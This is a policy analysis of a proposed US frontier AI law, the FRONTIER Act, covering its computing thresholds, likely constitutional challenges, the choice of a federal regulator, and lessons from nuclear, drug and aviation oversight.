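Congress can limit an agency's discretion by letting it change a rule in one direction only. Federal mine safety law prohibits any new safety standard that reduces the protection miners already have. The Energy Department may tighten efficiency standards for appliances but generally may not weaken them. These limits prevent a hostile agency from weakening a safeguard, but they can also prevent an agency from correcting a mistake.

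The FRONTIER Act's power over thresholds works the other way, because raising a threshold reduces the number of models and companies the law covers. This protects smaller developers from an overeager regulator, but an Under Secretary hostile to the law could raise the computing threshold to 10²⁸ and release most developers from it with a single regulation. A court might reject the increase if it excluded models that clearly presented catastrophic risk, but the lawsuit would take time.

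The next administration might then be unable to undo the change. It could try to repeal the regulation and return to 10²⁶, but a developer would argue that the bill allows only increases. Congress could prevent this with one sentence confirming that the Under Secretary may restore an earlier threshold.

Congress could also let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold within limits, such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, with a published reason for each change. The Under Secretary could raise it only after finding that the models losing coverage did not present catastrophic risk, and lower it only after identifying a dangerous capability that developers could now reach with less computing.

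The threshold would still stay where it was if the agency did nothing. To prevent that, Congress could have the threshold halve automatically every two years unless the Under Secretary found the reduction unnecessary. This schedule would still be cautious, since at Epoch's central estimate the computing needed for a given capability would fall to an eighth in that time. The lower threshold would also cover more small developers, whose duties would have to stay light.

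## Constitutional limits on a frontier AI statute

If an Under Secretary could raise or lower the computing threshold, that official would decide which companies the law covers, and a company harmed by a change would probably sue. It could argue that Congress had delegated too much power, or had not delegated this power clearly enough. Developers could also challenge the FRONTIER Act's penalties, its public reports and its use of private verifiers. Most of the July text would probably survive these challenges. Its weakest parts are the limits on challenging a provisional emergency order and the requirement that developers publish outsiders' criticism of them.

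### How much power Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power on to anyone else. But it may let an agency use judgment in carrying out a law if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount without naming a figure. The challengers called the payments a tax and argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. The Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a statute must make clear the general policy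 and the boundaries of the agency's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law. The word "sufficient" met the test because it barred the FCC from collecting either less or more than the subsidies required.

The test is lenient. The Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking an intelligible principle, both in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review's note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) points out. One let the president ban certain oil shipments without giving a criterion. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trade and industry throughout the country. The Court has upheld instructions to set "just and reasonable" rates and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

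The FRONTIER Act's main standard, that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, is at least as specific as "just and reasonable". The policy is to reduce catastrophic risk, and the bill sets boundaries by defining that risk in numbers of casualties and dollars and listing the kinds of incident that count. A challenger would point out that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the entire national economy, as power over frontier AI might. But the Court unanimously upheld the delegation to set air quality standards, which affected much of American industry.

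A better argument against the standard is that the bill does not explain how to value a model's benefits, but the Court has tolerated similar vagueness. It has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" by reading those words in light of the rest of the statute.

*Consumers' Research* also helps drafters who want a law to keep up with technology. Congress had described the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC would update, and the challengers objected that this let the agency redefine the program as it liked. The Court answered that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC still had to apply the statute's criteria. By the same reasoning, Congress could let the Under Secretary raise or lower the computing threshold if it listed the criteria for each. The decision also strongly supports the bill's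 registration fee, which must be "sufficient to offset the expenses" of registration, because that wording is very close to what the Court upheld.

The three dissenters, Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, wanted a stricter rule for taxes. But for now the Court seems to be losing interest in reviving the doctrine more broadly, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The blog suggests that the Court has found other ways to restrain agencies, through the major questions doctrine and by no longer deferring to agencies' interpretations.

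### Why old statutes are risky

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of a statute. The U.S. Supreme Court (2022) applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The EPA had long had the power to set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it had always chosen systems that made each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best "system" could include generating less electricity from coal across the country, and it projected that coal's share of electricity generation would fall from 38 to 27 percent by 2030.

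The Court rejected this reading. It was suspicious because the EPA had found a new and far-reaching power in an old, rarely used provision, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the power to "regulate" importation in a 1977 emergency powers act did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century, and that Congress mentions duties explicitly and sets strict limits when it delegates tariff powers. He also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, because an emergency can be a pretext for taking power from Congress. That refusal matters for AI because an official trying to stop a dangerous model under an old law would very likely call the situation an emergency.

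But only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts's discussion of major questions. Kagan and two other justices thought the tariffs failed under an ordinary reading of the statute. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the law professor Ronald Levin suggests that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to, partly because Barrett now treats it as a form of ordinary interpretation. A weaker doctrine would not much help an agency whose reading of a statute was weak to begin with, since the tariffs failed under both approaches.

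The Commerce Department's June letter about Fable 5 shares some of these weaknesses. The table compares it with an order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

| What a court would look at | Export-control letter | Section 8 order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the statute | Controlling exports | Stopping dangerous frontier models |
| Wording | Covers the letter only if using a model can count as an export | Expressly covers "development, deployment, or internal use" |
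| Past practice | Similar letters about chips and chipmaking equipment | None, but Congress would have just created the power |
| Action by Congress | The House passed a bill to add remote access | Congress would have enacted the power itself |

The government would have good replies in the Fable 5 case. One company lost the use of two models for 18 days, which is small beside the $430 billion student loan program that the Court rejected in 2023. Export controls also involve foreign affairs, where the three dissenters in the tariff case would have given the president more leeway. A court might therefore decide that the letter did not raise a major question, and ask only whether the export statute authorized it. Using the same statute to create a general licensing system for AI models would be much more vulnerable to a major questions challenge, as would using the Defense Production Act to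 try to halt large training runs.

An express grant is safer because courts applying the doctrine ask whether Congress meant to give the agency the power, and Section 8 grants it explicitly. But an official could still lose under the doctrine by reading another part of the new law too broadly. For example, if an official relied on the bill's ambiguous clause on IVOs and corrective action to order developers to rebuild their safeguards, a court would probably conclude that the official was claiming a large power from a minor clause about licensing. Congress should authorize corrective orders in a separate provision.

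### Who decides what unclear words mean

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially on a matter within its expertise, but they do not have to accept it.

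A common conclusion is that agencies can no longer keep AI rules up to date. The argument goes like this:

1. AI will change faster than Congress can amend a statute.
2. A lasting AI law therefore needs an agency that can adapt the details.
3. An agency can adapt a law only by reinterpreting its unclear words.
4. Courts no longer defer to those interpretations.
5. So an agency can no longer adapt the law.

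The first two premises are hard to dispute and the fourth is correct, but the third is false because an agency can also adapt a law by using power that Congress has expressly given it to write and revise rules. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognized that Congress may let an agency define a particular term, fill in the details of a program, or use its judgment under a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides how far the power extends and whether the agency has reasoned well, but it does not remake the policy choice. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway, the Court told judges to defer heavily to the factual and technical choices an agency makes within such a power.

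The argument does work against a statute that contains an unclear term and gives nobody the power to define it. Some terms in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives have this problem, and others do not.

| Term in the bill | Does an official have power to define it? | What a court would do |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial modification" of a model | Yes, the Under Secretary must set criteria by regulation | Check that the criteria fit the statute and have good reasons behind them |
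| "Loss of control" | No | Choose the best reading itself |
| "Imminent catastrophic risk" | No, though the Secretary decides whether a model presents one | Interpret the phrase itself, but mostly defer on the facts |

If the Under Secretary announced that "loss of control" covered every model that broke into an outside computer system, a developer could ask a court to adopt a narrower reading. Congress could prevent much of that dispute with two sentences:

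*The Under Secretary shall by regulation define "loss of control". The definition shall include any incident in which a frontier model gains unauthorized access to a computer system outside its developer's organization, and may include other incidents in which a developer cannot reliably direct or stop a frontier model.*

The first sentence is the kind of express grant of authority that *Loper Bright* allows. The second sets a minimum that a hostile Under Secretary could not remove. It also limits how far an ambitious one could go, which provides the boundary that the nondelegation doctrine requires.

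Drafters should also correct the bill's cross-references. The provision granting the power to raise the computing threshold refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 consists of numbered paragraphs. A court would almost certainly read this as paragraph 12, the definition of a frontier model, but correcting the error would remove an argument that a developer could otherwise make.

### Fines and the right to a jury

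The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in most kinds of lawsuits that English common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house judges. The Court reasoned that these fines are a punishment and that securities fraud closely resembles a common-law claim. The Court recognized an exception for "public rights", which covers areas such as immigration and patents, but has never fully defined it.

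In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld, 8–1, the procedure the FCC had used to fine four phone companies about $12 million to $80 million each over their handling of customers' location data. It did so because the orders to pay were not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A company could refuse to pay without owing interest or a further penalty, and the FCC could not hold the refusal against it. To collect, the Justice Department would have to prove the whole case again, before a jury if the company wanted one. The Court relied partly on the explicit statutory right to that trial, according to Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*.

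The FRONTIER Act avoids the jury-trial problem because it gives the Under Secretary no power to impose fines. The U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue in court, where the developer could ask for a jury. But the official who understands the technology would not decide whether to bring a case. Congress could reduce this drawback by copying the FCC's procedure. The Under Secretary would investigate and issue a nonbinding finding, and the developer could pay or wait for a trial.

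Emergency orders are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. If the government sued a developer for violating a final order, the developer could not argue in that case that the order was invalid. A jury could decide only whether the developer had disobeyed, not whether the model was dangerous. Congress can probably restrict the developer's defense in this way. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for breaking wartime price controls even though the defendants could challenge the controls only in a separate court.

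Unlike the defendants in *Yakus*, a developer under a provisional order might never have a court in which to challenge it, yet anyone who willfully violated the order could face up to ten years in prison. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that due process requires some meaningful review of an agency's decision before the government uses it to establish a crime. A hearing run by the Secretary who issued the order may not meet that requirement. A defendant could make this argument under the bill's exception for constitutional claims. Earlier court review would remove most of the problem.

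### Required reports and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel a company to speak as well as to silence it. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements, such a requirement must only be reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unduly burdensome. In 2014 the full federal appeals court in Washington used this test to uphold a rule requiring country-of-origin labels on meat.

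A law that falls outside *Zauderer* is harder to defend. If it concerns commercial speech, the government usually has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and fits that interest fairly closely. Other compelled speech generally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to California's requirement that some pregnancy clinics provide notices about state-funded abortions, because the notices were not about the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial topic.

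Lower courts have reached mixed results on laws that resemble the FRONTIER Act:

- In 2015 the appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule that made companies describe products as not "conflict free" if they might contain minerals that financed war in central Africa.
- In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The assessments would have gone to the state in confidence, so confidential reporting is not always safe.
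- In 2025 the western court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about price increases, including the reasons for them.
- In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had challenged the law, and the ruling came at an early stage of the case.

A company has a weaker constitutional objection to reporting facts about its own product than to giving an opinion on a disputed moral or political subject. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports should therefore be fairly safe from challenge, and so should test results. The date of a theft of model weights, for example, is a fact, even if the developer would rather not disclose it. Requiring a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, because the assessment contains a good deal of judgment and people disagree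 strongly about how dangerous AI is.

The government could reply that the bill lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so nobody has to endorse an official view of AI. The risks also concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, rather than opinions the government dislikes. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing shoppers about the origin of their meat. A court that rejected the lenient test might still uphold the reports under the intermediate one.

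The duty to publish outside reviews is harder to defend. A very large developer would have to put a summary and a redacted copy of its IVO's assessment on its own website, even if it thought the assessment was wrong. It could publish a rebuttal, but it would still have to distribute someone else's opinion that its safeguards were inadequate. The simplest remedy is for the Under Secretary to publish the redacted assessment instead, since the government may generally express its own views. Congress would have to write that duty into section 5, which currently exempts the assessments from public records requests.

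An emergency order that stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights could raise the opposite problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights have a weaker claim to protection, since almost nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers. The government would also argue that it was restricting what the model could do. But if a court treated the weights as speech, the order would be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow.

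### When a private verifier would have too much power

Congress faces stricter limits when it gives power to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a revised system in which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the same distinction to a private company that estimates how much money the telecommunications fund needs. The arrangement was lawful because the company's figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, no matter how often the FCC gave it.

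Two recent disputes show where the limit on giving government power to private bodies may fall. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rulemaking but rejected its enforcement powers, which two other appeals courts upheld. The Supreme Court sent the cases back in June 2025 for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. In the other dispute, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2024 that FINRA, the private body that oversees stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

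Under the July text, an IVO would be well within this limit, because it could not fine anyone or stop a model. It must also be independent of the AI industry, which avoids the danger of letting companies regulate their competitors.

Two details of the bill could still raise constitutional problems. It requires an applicant for an IVO license to explain its procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, which sounds like a power to give orders, although the rest of the bill refers to recommendations. A developer could also face fines for refusing an IVO's demand for records, with no clear right to ask the Under Secretary to review the demand first. In the telecommunications program, anyone harmed by the private company's action can ask the FCC to review it afresh. Congress could copy that right of review and replace "prescribing" with "recommending".

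A stronger version of the IVO system, in which a developer had to get an IVO's approval before releasing a model, would need more care because the IVO's refusal would have immediate legal effect, much like FINRA's expulsion of a firm. Congress could avoid this by having the IVO recommend a decision and the Under Secretary make it.

### The exposure of each provision

| Provision | Settled law | Prediction |
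|---|---|---|
| Benefit-and-risk standard | Congress may delegate if it sets a policy and boundaries | Very likely to survive |
| Agency changes to thresholds | An agency may update a program under statutory criteria | Increases survive; a cut below 10²⁶ fails unless Congress authorizes it |
| Power to issue emergency orders | The government must stay within the power Congress granted | Likely to survive |
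| Punishment for violating a provisional order | A criminal case generally needs some meaningful review of the agency decision behind it | Vulnerable as drafted |
| Civil penalties | The government may seek them in court, with a jury available | Very likely to survive |
| Incident reports and test results | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures get lenient review | Likely to survive |
| Published risk assessments | No Supreme Court decision on AI risk reports | Uncertain, but more likely than not to survive |
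| Developer's publication of IVO findings | No Supreme Court decision on a closely similar duty | Vulnerable as drafted |
| IVO assessments | Private bodies may advise an agency that keeps the final decision | Very likely to survive |

The July text also has no severability clause, which would tell courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part. Courts usually try to do this anyway, but a developer that defeated the publication duty might argue that Congress would not have wanted the IVO system without it. A severability clause would make that argument much harder to win.

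## Which body should regulate

A statute that survives in court still needs an agency to carry it out. For frontier AI, that agency must be able to:

- hire and keep experts whom developers would pay several times a federal salary;
- protect trade secrets, model weights and classified information;
- test models itself, so that it can check what a developer or an IVO reports;
- act within days when a model is dangerous;
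- resist pressure from both AI companies and politicians.

No candidate does all of this well. The table gives a rough judgment of each.

| Candidate | Experts | Secrets | Testing | Speed | Resisting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Commerce office | None yet | Fair | None yet | Good | Weak |
| CAISI | Good, but very few | Fair | Good | No power to act | Weak |
| Energy Department | Good | Very good | Good | Fair | Weak |
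| Intelligence-led task force | Good on hacking | Very good | Good on hacking | Good | Weak |
| Federal Trade Commission | Mostly lawyers | Fair | Weak | Slow | Weak |
| New commission | None yet | None yet | None yet | Slow | Slightly better |

### The Commerce Department and CAISI

The July U.S. House text creates its regulator in one line of the definitions section, which lets the Secretary appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the bill, points out that the text authorizes no money for the office, gives it no special hiring power and lets it charge only a limited fee. The June draft gave most of the same work to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale. CAISI's director would have licensed the verifiers and received the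 incident reports, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The July bill does not mention CAISI. The new official at Commerce would therefore have legal powers but no testers, because the department's testers would remain in CAISI, which has no legal powers. The simplest remedy would be to put CAISI under the new official.

A Commerce office has support in both parties. A bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney, like Obernolte and Trahan's group in the House, proposed an AI safety office there, with its own Under Secretary, in the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The department already enforces export controls, so some of its staff are used to classified information and urgent decisions. But it also promotes the AI industry, so a Secretary deciding whether to stop a model might also be deciding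 whether to promote its developer abroad. The department's American AI Exports Program had received 78 applications by late August, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

CAISI has experience testing models, but it is poorly funded and its leadership is unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now its acting director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super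 Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The center has published evaluations of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities with its British counterpart. The Wilson Center found no public record of how federal agencies use the results. The center then stopped publishing, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could soften the center's findings to please AI companies, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. It could gain influence and still lose the freedom to publish unfavorable findings.

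Bills in both chambers would write CAISI into law. In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved one that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called that figure "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress provides the money in separate appropriations bills. If each expert cost $300,000 a year including computing and overhead, an invented but plausible figure, $10 million would pay for about 33 people, $20 million for 67 and $100 million for 333.

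The Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, is sponsored by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, with Cantwell and two other cosponsors. Under the bill, CAISI would help companies and agencies develop good ways to assess AI, but its work would be voluntary and it would gain no new enforcement power. The bill would also raise the number of technical experts that CAISI's parent institute can hire under special rules from 15 to 30. One clause would let only CAISI and the company see material that the company marks as confidential. Read literally, the clause would stop CAISI from sharing that material with the Secretary of Commerce, even if it showed that a model was dangerous. If CAISI is to support emergency orders, the clause needs an exception.

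Establishing CAISI by statute would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself ensure that it has a director or publishes anything. Congress could require it to publish each evaluation within a fixed period, such as 90 days, with dangerous details redacted.

### Energy, intelligence and consumer protection

Hawley and Blumenthal would give the testing job to the Energy Department. Some of its 17 national laboratories design nuclear weapons, so it has scientists with security clearances, secure buildings and some of the world's fastest computers. But the department has no general power over AI developers today. It also has a conflict of interest like Commerce's, because it is choosing federal land for AI data centers and selected four sites in its first round.

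Young's bill offers a sensible compromise. The Commerce Department's standards institute and the Energy Department would run a voluntary testing program for seven years, using classified facilities where necessary. Their laboratories would supply the evidence but wouldn't decide what companies may do. A mandatory version could leave those decisions to a regulator in another department.

The current administration relies heavily on intelligence officials. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House's AI task force, and the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June executive order. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make NSA testing compulsory. These agencies can protect secrets, and they understand hacking better than any civilian regulator. But the NSA also spies on foreign computers, so it may value a model that is good at breaking into them.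 In that case, it would not be an ideal judge of whether a company should have built the model.

Outsiders also find it hard to check the intelligence agencies' work. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there are no published criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and proposes that the standards institute write some. Even senators who want a bigger federal role have had to ask the task force for it. In October, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to its chair and to the White House science adviser, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they wanted new safety standards and more rigorous testing, including of whether models can escape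 their test environments. No statute establishes the task force, so the next president could dissolve it.

The Federal Trade Commission has more legal power than most of the other candidates. It can demand documents, sue companies and write some binding rules. It had a budget of about $425 million in fiscal 2025 and more than a thousand staff, most of whom work on mergers, fraud and privacy. Its investigations often take years, and it has no laboratory for testing frontier models. The commission is better suited to punishing a developer for a false safety claim than to judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

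### A new commission, or no new body

A separate AI agency was briefly a popular idea in 2023. Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a commission to license the largest technology platforms. A commission usually has several members from both parties, serving staggered terms. An AI commission could concentrate on AI and would not have to promote the industry. But it might need a year or two to set up offices, staff, secure systems and procedures before it could start work.

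The White House framework of March 2026 recommends using existing regulators and industry-led standards instead of a new rulemaking body. This makes sense for most uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration knows more about medical devices than an AI commission would, and bank regulators know more about lending. A new body might duplicate their work and give companies two sets of rules.

The argument is weaker for frontier models, because the main dangers arise before anyone uses a model in a particular industry. If a developer loses control of a model during testing, or a foreign government steals its weights, no industry regulator is clearly responsible. The framework's main proposal for frontier models, more technical capacity in the national security agencies, would not settle who is responsible.

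A Commerce office that included CAISI and could use the Energy Department's laboratories seems the best available choice. It could start sooner than a commission, and its staff would know more about AI than the FTC's. Its main weakness would be its exposure to political pressure, but since June 2026 a commission has had little legal protection against that either.

### Under Secretary or assistant secretary

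The July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act differ on who would choose the regulator.

| | July text | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Assistant secretary |
| Office | Not described | Office of AI Security |
| Chosen by | Secretary of Commerce | President |
| Senate vote | No | Yes |

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate "principal" officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without Senate confirmation. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that inferior officers are those whom Senate-confirmed officials direct and supervise. In 2021 it found that patent judges had too much power for inferior officers, because no Senate-confirmed official could review their decisions. In 2025 it upheld the appointment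 of a panel of health experts by a department head who could dismiss them and review their recommendations.

Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would write regulations and license IVOs, and the bill does not expressly let the Secretary review those decisions. A court would probably find that the Secretary supervises the Under Secretary enough through general authority over the department and the power to dismiss. Still, a company denied an IVO license could argue that the Under Secretary held office unlawfully. Senate confirmation removes that argument, because it is a valid way to appoint both principal and inferior officers.

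Confirmation would let senators question a nominee in public and reject one who seemed too close to a developer. All the other Under Secretaries of Commerce go through it. An assistant secretary ranks below an Under Secretary and might find it harder to get the Secretary's attention, though an assistant secretary already runs the department's telecommunications agency.

Senate confirmation can also take months, but three sets of rules would be due 180 days after enactment. The federal law on acting officials covers posts whose last holder has died, resigned or become unable to serve, so it may not cover a new post that nobody has held. Congress could name an existing official to run the office until the Senate confirms someone.

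Neither method of appointment would do much to limit the president's control over the bill's strongest power, the emergency order. The July text gives that power to the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The president could tell the Secretary to stop a model, or to leave a dangerous one alone, and dismiss a Secretary who refused. Congress could at least require the Under Secretary to give advice in writing and the Secretary to send it to the committees that receive the orders, so that a Secretary who ignored a warning would have to explain why.

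### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until 2026, Congress could try to protect a regulator by making it a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason. The law creating the FTC allowed dismissal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these reasons.

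On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for the president, 6–3, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that the FTC's protection against dismissal violates the separation of powers, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
2. An official who uses that power must answer to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the official at will.
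3. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.

This reasoning would clearly apply to an AI commission that wrote rules for developers or stopped their models. The Court did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss inferior officers appointed by a department head. It also treated the Federal Reserve as a special case, and on the same day ruled against the president's attempt to fire one of its governors (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). That exception depends on the history of central banking, so it would not apply to an AI regulator.

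The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, set procedures, and require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. Quorum and supermajority rules are risky for a safety regulator. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because the president had fired a member and left it without a quorum. A supermajority rule could block an urgent order. But Congress could require a supermajority only for decisions that weaken a safeguard, which would make a commission slightly better than a single official at resisting pressure.

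Fixed terms now offer much less protection, because the president can end one early. They still give the Senate a regular chance to review the regulator, and an early dismissal draws attention. Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal to lawmakers within a few days after it happens. That requirement would be easier to defend in court than one that delayed the dismissal.

Independent funding helps an agency only if its leaders want the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In 2025, the bureau's new acting director declined to request a quarterly payment, and Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could receive. The statute creating an AI regulator could make payments automatic, but the regulator's leaders could still refuse to spend the money.

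Reporting duties and published reasons may be the strongest protections left, because they apply to whoever holds the office. Section 8 would require the Secretary to publish final emergency orders, renewals and decisions to lift orders, with a justification for any redactions, and to report to Congress twice a year. But the bill would not require the Secretary to explain a failure to act, even after an IVO warned of an imminent catastrophe. Congress could require the Secretary to send the committees a written answer to such a warning within a week.

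The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the market for IVOs. That office works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Congress could broaden the yearly report to cover the regulator's performance, including missed deadlines and unanswered warnings. The office could not enforce the law, but its investigators' jobs would not depend on the officials they criticized.

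### Lessons from reactors, drugs and airliners

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it because the two jobs conflicted, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This is the best historical argument against giving AI regulation to a department that also promotes AI, though a separate office inside the department would reduce the conflict.

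Even with separation, licensing was slow and costly. The new commission approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, though slow growth in electricity demand and the high cost of reactors explain much of that gap. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing an application that it submitted at the end of 2016. The commission certified the design in January 2023. The commission charges applicants by the hour, so a slower review costs them more. In 2024 Congress lowered the hourly rate for advanced reactors.

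A six-year review would be useless for AI because developers would replace the model several times before the review ended. The comparison with nuclear reactors is imperfect, since a reactor design stays the same for decades and engineers can calculate many of its risks. But an AI licensing law should at least set a deadline for reviews and keep the regulator from billing applicants by the hour.

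Drug regulation shows how fees can fund faster reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs, and the agency promised to meet deadlines. The FDA hired more reviewers, and review times for standard drugs roughly halved over the next decade. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees pay for about two-thirds of the human drug program. The agency may collect them only if Congress provides a minimum amount of its own funding, which keeps Congress from replacing that funding with fees.

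The FDA's fee program expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. Critics think this gives companies too much influence over their regulator. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data.

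An AI regulator would depend on far fewer companies. If five very large developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, which is at most 0.6 percent of the average yearly AI spending needed to qualify for that tier. But if one company dropped out, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income unless the others paid more. Setting fees by a formula in the statute would be safer than letting the companies renegotiate them. Drug companies also have a reason to pay for faster reviews, because they cannot sell a drug without approval. Developers would need no approval under the July bill, so they might prefer a slow, underfunded office.

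Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies too much on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. During certification of the 737 MAX, about 45 officials oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing at an early stage, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The officials deciding on pilot training did not know that Boeing had expanded an automatic system that could push the plane's nose down. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

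In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the appointment of such employees and prohibited interference with their work. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be more independent than these employees, since they could not be part of the AI industry. The Boeing employees are more like a developer's own safety team, which decides what an IVO hears about first. A regulator with a few dozen staff and no testers would struggle to notice what the safety team or the IVO had missed.

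### Capture and misuse

Capture happens when a regulator starts serving the companies it regulates. Misuse happens when officials use the regulator to reward friends or punish critics. Both can happen in the same agency, which might go easy on one developer and shut down another's model for political reasons.

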